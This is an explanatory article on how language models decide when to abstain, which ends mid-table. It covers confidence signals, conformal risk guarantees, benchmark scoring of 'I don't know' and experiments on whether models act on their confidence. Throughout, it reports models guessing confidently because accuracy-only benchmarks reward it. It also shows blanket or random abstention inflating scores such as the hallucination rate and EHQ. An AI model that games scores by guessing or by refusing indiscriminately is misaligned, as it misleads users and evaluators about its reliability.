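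A good curve may also be due to something outside the model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions, but a separate program determined the confidence by comparing each claim with the evidence. Accuracy differed little between the models, while withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced risk. That reduction makes the whole system more useful, but it is not evidence that the language models recognised their own errors.

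### The same check on two sets of questions

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether asking a model to check its own answer helps it decide when to abstain. Five open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers difficult school science, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The paper measured confidence with a version of the p(true) method from the first section, which needs a second prompt.

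Phalod compared this self-verification with a signal that needs no second prompt. It takes the average log-probability of the tokens in each option and converts these averages into probabilities for the options. Both signals apply to the same answers, so any difference between their curves comes from ranking. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that gained most:

| | ARC: average log-probability | ARC: self-verification | TruthfulQA: average log-probability | TruthfulQA: self-verification |
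|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| AURC | 0.364 | 0.143 | 0.416 | 0.371 |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 36% | 12% | 39% | 35% |
| Coverage at 10% risk | 0.9% | 46% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Accuracy on ARC was 60%, so a random ranking would have an AURC of about 0.40 and a perfect one about 0.09. Self-verification's AURC was 83% of the way from the random value to the perfect one. On TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 53%, a random ranking would have an AURC of 0.47 and a perfect one 0.13, and self-verification got only 30% of the way. A user willing to accept a 10% error rate would get answers to nearly half the ARC questions but almost none of the TruthfulQA questions.

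One possible explanation is that a model can notice a slip in its reasoning but will repeat a misconception when asked again. Phalod offers this only as an interpretation, since the two sets of questions differ in many other ways.

A third signal, which adds up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens instead of averaging them, also needs no second prompt. For the same Qwen model, its AURC was almost as good as self-verification's on ARC (0.154) and much better on TruthfulQA (0.266). Much of self-verification's large gain on ARC therefore comes from comparing it with a weak baseline, whose AUROC2 was barely above chance.

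Summing instead of averaging also changes which option the model picks, so this comparison mixes ranking with accuracy. For Microsoft's Phi-2 on ARC, self-verification had a higher AUROC2 than summed scores (0.76 against 0.69) but a worse AURC (0.275 against 0.233). Summing must have produced more right answers. Its error rate was 32.7% at 80% coverage, so its overall error rate was at most 46.2%, even if every remaining answer was wrong. The answers used for self-verification had an error rate of 46.6%. The true gap is probably much larger, because the remaining answers are unlikely to have all been wrong.

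Self-verification sometimes did harm. On TruthfulQA, the smallest model, TinyLlama-1.1B, had an AUROC2 of 0.36, which means that it was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rewording the opening sentence of the checking prompt moved AUROC2 from 0.55 to 0.62. These models are small, so the exact figures may not carry over to the leading ones, but a confidence signal still needs testing on the kind of question it will be used on, against the best alternative that takes little compute.

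### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that gives 5% errors on past questions may give more on new ones, partly through luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method allows for this. It takes a set of marked questions that played no part in training the model, a target risk and a small permitted chance of failure, δ. For a given threshold, it counts the mistakes k among the m answers released and finds the error rate b that satisfies

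$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

If the true error rate were b, the system would make k or fewer mistakes only with probability δ, so b is a conservative upper limit on the true rate. The method searches for a threshold that releases as many answers as possible while keeping b below the target. Because it tries several thresholds, it divides δ among them.

Suppose Model B releases 80 answers and all are right. With δ at 5% and a single threshold, b solves (1 − b)⁸⁰ = 0.05, which gives 3.7%. A perfect record on 80 answers therefore supports a promise of an error rate under 4%, but not under 1%, which would take about 300 answers without a mistake.

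Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network that was 93.5% accurate. They set a target error rate of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, and used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold. On another 5,000 images, the system answered 79% and got 0.9% of those wrong. The guarantee holds for any confidence signal, but a poor signal makes the system abstain more. Model A could meet a 10% target only by never answering.

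A later method, from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), limits the average error. It chooses the least strict setting that would still meet the target if one extra question went as badly as possible. The average is over possible sets of marked questions as well as new questions, so an unlucky set can still produce a setting that is too lax. The proof also requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes stricter.

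Selective risk doesn't meet that requirement, because a stricter threshold can remove right answers and leave wrong ones. System C's risk, for example, is 10% if it releases its top 10 answers but 100% if it releases only the top one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the requirement isn't met, the method can miss its target by almost any amount. Generalised risk meets the requirement, because raising the threshold can never add a released mistake. But controlling generalised risk guarantees less, since a system that keeps it at 5% could answer 10% of the questions and get half of those wrong.

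*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the approach to selective risk. The new guarantee depends on stability, meaning how much the risk changes when one marked question is added or removed. If the threshold barely moves, the target needs only a small safety margin. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos used 1,000 pictures to choose a threshold for 90% accuracy, and estimated a margin of 0.6 percentage points by resampling the data. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the margin and slightly above with it. The paper does not prove that this estimate is reliable, and leaves that to future work.

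All these guarantees assume that the marked questions and the new ones are like random draws from the same source. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They used a bound like Geifman and El-Yaniv's to set thresholds for three small open models on multiple-choice questions, then changed the mix of question groups. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials.

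Salem and colleagues reduced the problem by setting separate thresholds for groups of questions, such as hard questions within one subject. For two of the models on ARC-Challenge, none of 500 trials then exceeded the limit, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder benchmark MMLU-Pro, one of these models abstained on every question and the other still exceeded the limit slightly. Separate thresholds can protect against a new mix of familiar groups, but not against a kind of question that was absent from the marked set.

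### Comparing systems that abstain by themselves

In many chatbots, the model itself determines when to answer "I don't know", sometimes because its developers trained it to. Such a system has no external threshold to adjust, so its error rate and the share of questions it answers give a single point on the graph instead of a curve.

Two such points can be hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model gets only 0.05% of all questions wrong, compared with 8% for the second, but it also gets only about 5% right, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Even withholding answers at random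 would reduce the share of all questions that a model gets wrong.

The solution is to compare systems at the same coverage. If one system abstains on its own and answers 60% of the questions, the evaluator sets the other's threshold so that it also answers 60%, then compares their selective risks. This works only if at least one system has an adjustable threshold. Adding a threshold to a model that already abstains can lower its coverage but not raise it, because the threshold can't recover answers the model never gave.

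Even at matched coverage, a system can have lower risk because it gives better answers or because it withholds the right ones. Zhang and colleagues separate the two. Let r₀ be the error rate of the original model when it answers everything, and c the coverage after abstention. Then

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

G<sub>ans</sub> is the net number of answers the new system corrects (mistakes it corrects minus right answers it makes wrong) divided by the number of questions it answers. G<sub>dis</sub> is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. For System B with a threshold of 50%, r₀ is 0.2, c is 0.75, G<sub>ans</sub> is 0 because the answers don't change, and G<sub>dis</sub> is 18/25, or 0.72. The risk is 0.267 − 0 − 0.240 = 0.027, as before.

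Zhang and colleagues used this to compare a model trained to abstain with the same model before that training. The untrained model abstained when the agreement in meaning among its sampled answers fell below a threshold. Average G<sub>dis</sub> was almost the same, at 84.3% for the trained model and 84.6% for the untrained model with the threshold. The trained model's advantage came from its better answers.

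A model can attempt about as many questions as it is able to answer and still choose the wrong ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen3-4B to decide, before attempting a maths problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. A problem counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and was capable of solving 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its decisions were right. Attempting every problem would have been the right decision more often, 81.8% of the time. A version trained by a different method made the right decision on 87.8% of the problems.

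## How should a benchmark score "I don't know"?

Most benchmarks give a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p\ge 0$$

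An abstention always scores 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it says "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60 and makes no mistakes. If it guesses, it scores about 64 and makes about 36 mistakes, yet an accuracy leaderboard will rank it higher than if it had abstained. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for "I don't know".

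Their explanation also includes a proof that a model trained to imitate text will make errors at least roughly twice as often as it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. Later training could teach the model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, but developers have little reason to do this if it lowers the model's scores.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a mistake. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If t is 75%, for example, the penalty is 3 points. This formula comes from setting t equal to the previous section's threshold, λ/(1 + λ), and solving for the penalty λ. They want this scoring in the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, because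 a few specialised hallucination tests won't change much if the other benchmarks still reward guessing.

Without a stated penalty for wrong answers, a model with 60% confidence in its answer has no basis for deciding whether to give it. Stating the penalty also lets an evaluator repeat the same questions at several values of t and check that the model answers fewer of them as t rises.

An incentive to abstain at the right time doesn't give a model the ability to do so. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a rescaled version of the same rule, in which a right answer earns 1 − t, a mistake loses t and abstaining earns 0. They trained the open model Qwen3-14B on this reward with reinforcement learning and found no consistent improvement from the changes they tested. On one question set, NQ-Open, even their best method for choosing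 which answers to release scored below 0 on average. Abstaining on every question would have scored higher, so any benchmark that penalizes mistakes should report the score for always abstaining.

The right penalty is often unclear, as the previous section noted, and changing it can reverse the ranking of two models. A stated penalty also tests whether the model follows the instruction, because a model could know which answers are doubtful but ignore the penalty when deciding whether to answer. The next section covers experiments on this. A benchmark also can't remove the commercial incentive to guess if users prefer a chatbot that always answers.

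### SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA, which *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single agreed answer. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The headline F-score is the harmonic mean of two rates, the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of its attempts that were right. With C right answers, A attempts and N questions, this simplifies to

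$$F=\frac{2C}{N+A}$$

In September 2025, OpenAI used SimpleQA to illustrate the argument about guessing. The first three rows of the table give OpenAI's figures for two of its reasoning models, and the last two rows are calculated from those figures.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Incorrect | 26% | 75% |
| Not attempted | 52% | 1% |
| Selective risk | 54% | 76% |
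| F-score | 30% | 24% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it made almost three times as many mistakes. GPT-5-thinking-mini has the higher F-score. OpenAI released it despite its lower accuracy, so developers don't always follow the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

The F-score still encourages a lot of guessing. An extra guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right is above F/2, so o4-mini would gain from any guess with more than a 12% chance of being right. Since F can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 50%, and it is lowest for the models with the lowest scores.

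### What the Omniscience hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, publishes a benchmark with an explicit penalty. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and corrected others, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

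The main score, first called the Omniscience Index and now the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer lowers the score as much as a correct one raises it, so λ is 1 and a model should answer when it is at least 50% sure.

The benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which many readers will take to be the share of a model's answers that are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives a different formula:

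$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator is every question that the model did not get right. Correct answers don't count at all.

In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort led the benchmark with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. It must therefore have got about 12% of the questions wrong, which leaves 9% that it answered partially or not at all. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. If none of the 9% were partial answers, its coverage is 91% and its selective risk is 12/91, or about 13%. So roughly one in eight of its answers is wrong, not more than half. (Because the published figures are rounded, the hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

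Oddly, this formula raises a model's hallucination rate when the model replaces an "I don't know" with a right answer, because the denominator shrinks. If Claude Fable 5.2 did this on 1% of the questions, its rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

The effect also appears in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, which gives a weight of 10% to Omniscience accuracy and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 earns about 10.04 out of 15 points from these two parts. With the extra right answers it would earn 10.00, so knowing more would slightly lower its score. A model that abstained on every question would earn 5 points, half as many as the best model on the benchmark.

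Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model from Liquid AI, at 8%. Suppose LFM3-1.7B gets 5% of the questions right (an invented figure, but a plausible one for a model of its size). It would then get 8% of the other 95% wrong, or 7.6% of all questions. It would answer only about one question in eight, and 60% of its answers would be wrong.

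The Gemini result is more impressive. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis credits the model's higher Intelligence Index score partly to fewer hallucinations. Argon's 4% hallucination rate means it got at most about 4% of all questions wrong, compared with 12% for Claude Fable 5.2. But the third-highest net score is 64, and no Gemini model is in the top three, so Argon got at most about 66% right.

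Which model scores higher depends on the penalty λ. Suppose Argon got 60% right and 1.6% wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 would then lead by 67 to 58 with λ at 1, and Argon would lead by 54 to 31 with λ at 4. They would tie at a λ of about 1.8. Neither result shows which model detects its own errors better, because their coverage differs.

### Abstaining more without knowing more

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Its developer then trains two versions that each decline half of the questions. One declines at random, and the other mostly declines questions it would have got wrong.

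| | Answers everything | Declines 50 at random | Declines 50 selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 100% | 38% | 23% |
| Omniscience net score | −20 | −10 | 20 |
| SimpleQA F-score | 40% | 27% | 47% |
| Selective risk | 60% | 60% | 30% |

Declining at random cuts the hallucination rate from 100% to 38%, although the model is no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. It also raises the net score, because the model started with more wrong answers than right ones; the net score would fall if it had started with more right answers. The F-score falls, but it would also fall if a model selectively declined questions on which it had a 30% chance of being right.

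Declining at random doesn't lower selective risk, which stays at 60%. Selective risk should be reported with coverage, because a model can get a selective risk of 0 by answering only one very easy question. The most direct way to check whether the model declined the right questions is to make it answer them. In this example, it would have got 20 of the 50 declined questions right when it declined at random, compared with 5 of the 50 when it declined selectively.

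By this test, GPT-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA result seems to reflect more than declining questions indiscriminately. If o4-mini had declined half the questions at random, its selective risk would have stayed at 76%, whereas GPT-5-thinking-mini's was 54%. They are different models, so greater knowledge may explain some of the gap.

Terven and colleagues' experiment gives cleaner evidence because it kept the answers the same. They first filtered Qwen3-14B's answers with a calibrated version of p(true), the self-check from the first section. They then replaced that filter with a copy of the model trained on 8,000 marked answers to predict whether an answer was right. On TriviaQA questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% while selective risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

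The share of all questions that received a right answer rose from about 16% to 26%, while the share that received a wrong one stayed below 5%. A system can't get that result by becoming more or less cautious overall. The marking required an exact match with an accepted answer, but the finding held in a partial check by people.

### Questions with no answer and questions the model can't answer

The questions in SimpleQA and Omniscience have known answers, so a model should abstain only when it doesn't know them. Other benchmarks include questions that nobody could answer. For example, "Anna buys some apples at 40p each. How much does she spend?" can't be answered because it doesn't give the number of apples. A model can detect this by reading the question carefully, without any information about the limits of its own knowledge. But the wording of "Who won the 1931 Norwegian chess championship?"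 doesn't show whether a particular model knows the answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests the ability to recognise questions that have no proper answer. It combines 20 datasets that include questions with missing information, false premises, outdated facts, subjective answers and answers that nobody knows. Its main measure is abstention recall:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{unanswerable questions on which the model abstains}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}}$$

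A model that refuses every question has a recall of 100%, because it abstains on all the unanswerable ones. The problem shows up in its precision, the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. If 60 of 100 questions are unanswerable, its precision is only 60%, which is what it would average by abstaining at random.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and found that larger ones were little better at abstaining. Training models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on maths and science, where reasoning models are strongest. Some models gave definite answers even when their reasoning included doubts. A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions to the model) helped but didn't solve the problem.

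One plausible explanation is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, where a model earns no reward for saying that a problem is impossible.

These results are from June 2025 and may no longer hold for the leading models. GPT-5-thinking-mini is a reasoning model and declined half of SimpleQA, so reasoning training doesn't have to remove abstention. There is also no sign in Claude Fable 5.2's Omniscience results that more reasoning leads to more errors. When its effort was raised from "high" to "max", its accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and its wrong answers fell from about 13% to 12%. But both benchmarks test gaps in a model's knowledge, so neither shows whether newer reasoning models notice that a problem has no answer.

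### A measure of epistemic honesty

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tried to cover several reasons for abstaining at once. Their 3,000 questions come in four equal groups:

- questions about people, places and works that they invented
- questions about events after the model's training data ends
- real but very obscure facts
- questions about a short document from which they removed the answer

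They say that their questions, unlike those in earlier work, have definite answers that are unavailable to the model. This isn't quite right, since nobody can answer a question about an invented institute. But the wording doesn't show that the institute is invented, so the model has to notice that the name is unfamiliar. For the documents with missing answers, it only has to read the text.

The results fit this distinction. Across 14 models, scores on the first three groups were strongly correlated with one another (0.82 to 0.95), but none was clearly related to scores on the incomplete documents. Amazon's Nova Pro came first on the incomplete documents and tenth on the invented names, while Claude 4 Sonnet came eleventh on the documents and first on the names. With only 14 models, a moderate relationship is still possible, but someone choosing a model to answer questions about documents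 shouldn't rely on a test of general knowledge.

The Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) combines three scores. EHQ₁ is the share of responses in which the model abstains or hedges. EHQ₂ is the share in which it avoids a plain false answer. EHQ₃ is 1 minus the expected calibration error of its stated confidence, calculated only on its plain answers. The total is

$$\mathrm{EHQ}=0.30\,\mathrm{EHQ}_1+0.45\,\mathrm{EHQ}_2+0.25\,\mathrm{EHQ}_3$$

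An abstention counts towards both of the first two scores and earns 0.75. A plain right answer counts only towards the second and earns 0.45, and a wrong one earns nothing. Calibration aside, a model therefore does better by abstaining than by giving a right answer. That makes some sense for questions chosen because models shouldn't be able to answer them, but the models gave plain right answers to 24% of the obscure questions.

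A model that abstained 2,999 times and gave one right answer with 100% confidence would have an EHQ of almost exactly 1. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining on every question maximises the first two scores, and they recommend reporting EHQ alongside performance on answerable questions.

They ran the models from 2 to 5 August 2026 with extended reasoning turned off. The last two columns here are calculated from their published scores, with hedged answers counted as abstentions.

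| Model | EHQ | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.81 | 26% | 61% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.80 | 14% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.59 | 43% | 76% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | 43% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 62% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.41 | 72% | 88% |

The selective risks are high because half of the questions have no right answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-4o have the same selective risk, so the large gap between their EHQs mostly reflects how often they answered. GPT-4o answered much too often for a set like this, but it also answered 13% of the questions correctly, compared with 3% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. DeepSeek V4 and Gemma 4 31B make a fairer comparison because their coverage is the same. DeepSeek's lower risk means that it either chose better which questions to answer or knew more of the obscure facts.

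To rule out blanket abstention on the incomplete documents, Şenol and colleagues put the missing answers back and asked again. The models abstained on 96.6% of the incomplete versions and answered 99.2% of the complete ones correctly, so they were responding to the missing information. The other three groups have no such control, so a model could score well on them by tending to abstain on any unusual question.

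A program sorted the responses and often missed abstentions and hedges. When people labelled a sample of 560 responses, the models' average EHQ₁ was 0.14 higher than the program's figure. The program underrated the Claude models less than the others, so it probably exaggerated their lead. The four Claude models still took the top four places under the human labels, although the sample had only 40 responses from each model.

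## Does a model's uncertainty change what it does?

A stated penalty for mistakes only helps if the model uses its uncertainty to decide when to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models do this. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that ten models hardly abstained more as the penalty rose to 100 points. Servajean and Servajean found that a warning about risk usually made models more cautious. The three experiments used different questions, prompts and models, and none is quite as clear as its headline result.

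### Does confidence predict abstention?

Kumaran and colleagues wanted to measure confidence before the option to abstain could affect it. In the first phase of their experiment, each model answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four options and no way to decline. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen option, adjusted by temperature scaling. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". In the second phase, they asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

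OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token-probability confidence from the first phase predicted which ones much better than the question's wording, the amount of relevant text on Wikipedia, or the question's difficulty, measured as GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options shuffled. In a regression with all these predictors, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as any other. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B gave broadly similar results.

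Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. This estimate depends on which regression is used. The coefficients from a regression with confidence as the only predictor give 56%. The shift from abstaining to answering was also very gradual. If the halfway point is 77%, GPT-4o would still abstain about 27% of the time at 97% confidence.

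Confidence was the best available predictor, but it left most of the variation unexplained. The fit was 0.11 for confidence alone and 0.02 for difficulty alone, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Did the models abstain on the right questions?

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it answered 43.4% of them and got 69.1% of those right. Its accuracy rose by about five percentage points, which is a small gain for a model that abstained on more than half of the questions.

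The fair comparison is with a filter that releases the same share of answers, choosing those in which the model had the highest first-phase confidence. On these questions, that confidence had an AUROC2 of 0.75. (The paper's main text gives 0.90, from the step in which Kumaran and colleagues fitted the temperature.) If the confidence of right and wrong answers forms two bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUROC2 of 0.75 would reach about 82% accuracy at 43.4% coverage. The table gives the same estimate for the other models. Its coverage and accuracy figures are calculated from the published counts of right, wrong and withheld answers, because some of the paper's percentages don't match those counts.

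| Model | Accuracy with no option to abstain | Coverage with the option | Accuracy on answered questions | Estimated accuracy of a confidence filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 43.4% | 69.1% | 82% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 56.2% | 71.4% | 78% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 18.0% | 76.7% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 72.8% | 57.1% | 60% |

GPT-4o's abstentions achieved less than a third of the improvement that its own confidence made possible. If its answers had otherwise stayed the same, it would have withheld about 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least 1.5 times the credit for a right one. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o because adding abstention as a fifth option also changed some of its answers. Its top choice among the four real options matched its first-phase choice on only 82% of the questions.

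Stated confidence may explain part of the loss. It was much worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC2s between 0.53 and 0.60 for the four models. Yet it helped predict abstention in all four, even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for token probability. For Gemma, stated confidence predicted abstention better than token probability did, although its AUROC2 of 0.53 was barely above chance. Kumaran and colleagues see this as a sign that models evaluate their answers in a second, partly separate way. If so, this second evaluation affects whether the models abstain, even though it is only weakly related to whether their answers are right.

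The prompt probably matters too. It said that some questions might have no correct option, instructed the model to choose 5 if it didn't see a clearly correct answer, and added that it is "better to be safe than sorry". Every question did have a correct option, but an abstention could still reflect suspicion that the question was faulty rather than low confidence in the model's own answer. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions even with this prompt, and Kumaran and colleagues excluded it from the analysis.

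### What did the steering experiment change?

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't prove that one causes the other. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues therefore changed Gemma's internal activations directly, using a technique called activation steering:

1. They recorded Gemma's activations at the end of the second-phase prompt, just before it answered.
2. They took 25 questions on which it strongly preferred a real option to abstaining and 25 on which the two were close. It had answered all 50 correctly.
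3. They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first, which gave a "high-confidence" direction.
4. They added this direction, or its opposite, to Gemma's activations while it answered 500 other questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. This is good evidence that something along the steering direction controls whether Gemma abstains.

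This is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose the two groups by the gap between the probability of the best real option and the probability of abstaining. The best option's average probability was 0.64 in one group and 0.29 in the other, but the probability of abstaining also differed, at 0.12 and 0.27. The direction may therefore represent confidence in the answer, readiness to abstain, or both.

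Kumaran and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attribute 67% of steering's effect on abstention to a shift in confidence from abstaining towards the real options, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every real option. The supposed intermediate step is a change in the gap between those same probabilities. It is so close to the decision that it would account for most of the effect whether steering had changed Gemma's confidence or only its readiness to abstain.

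Two other results suggest that readiness to abstain was at least part of it. Gemma answered only a third of the questions when steering made it most cautious, but got just 59.2% of those right, compared with 55.1% in the first phase. And Gemma's first-phase activations predicted its later abstentions well even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for both kinds of confidence. A signal trained to detect right answers didn't help predict abstention beyond the two confidence measures, so what the activations added wasn't knowledge of which answers were right.

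A cleaner test would build the direction from activations in the first phase, when Gemma had no option to abstain. If adding that direction reduced abstention in the second phase, confidence would be the more likely explanation. Kumaran and colleagues used second-phase activations because steering usually works best with a direction taken from the context where it will be applied. That is a sensible way to get a strong effect, but it makes the effect harder to interpret.

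### Can a model follow a stated threshold?

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues prompted the model to rate its confidence silently, answer only if it was more than T% confident, and otherwise choose option 5 to ask an all-knowing "oracle" for advice. They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

All four models abstained more as T rose, but they gave different weights to the threshold and to their own confidence. The regression puts the halfway point, the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, at roughly

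$$T_{50} = \text{scale}\times\text{confidence} + \text{shift}$$

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. The scale was 0.66 for Gemma, 1.05 for DeepSeek, 1.49 for Qwen and 1.80 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's shift was −97.6, so when it was 80% confident, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46% (1.80 × 80 − 97.6). It should have answered at any threshold below 80%.

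*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a later paper on stated scoring rules, points to an even clearer failure. At a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions. Each question had four options, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right, which is above the threshold, and the model should never have abstained. One possible explanation is that the prompt offered free help from an oracle, which a model aiming only for correct answers would always accept.

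DeepSeek's scale was close to ideal, but its transition was the most gradual of the four, so it often made the wrong choice on both sides of the threshold. For GPT-4o, raising the threshold by 10 points improved the accuracy of its answers by only about one percentage point.

With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so the chosen prompt was not an outlier. But because they chose the prompt for producing abstention, the experiment can show only that Gemma is able to follow a threshold, not that it normally will.

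### Ten models that ignored the penalty

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, introduced a test called RiskEval. Its prompt states that a right answer scores 1 point, "ABSTAIN" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. The model has to work out for itself the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which is λ/(1 + λ). The paper tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school maths).

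As λ rose to 100, abstention rates stayed almost flat, and so did stated confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues then used two measures to compare each decision with the one that the model's own stated confidence called for. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that match. Regret is the expected score lost by those that don't. For an answer with stated confidence c, the expected score is

$$c-\lambda(1-c)=(1+\lambda)\left(c-\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)$$

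and abstaining scores 0, so making the wrong choice loses the absolute value of this amount. Suppose a model states 76% confidence and answers when λ is 10. The threshold is 91%, and its regret is 11 × (0.91 − 0.76), or about 1.6 points. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a normalised regret of 0.15, the distance between its confidence and the threshold.

Both measures assume that the model's stated confidence is accurate, so an overconfident model can do well on them. A model that writes "100%" after every answer and never abstains has perfect consistency and no regret, however many mistakes it makes. Something similar happened on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. Qwen3-Next-Thinking had the lowest regret of the ten models and the second-highest consistency, but one of the lower scores. The thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest consistency and a considerably better score.

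Wang, Zhou and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence. The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ, and a model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam: own decisions | Humanity's Last Exam: threshold applied | GPQA: own decisions | GPQA: threshold applied |
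|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
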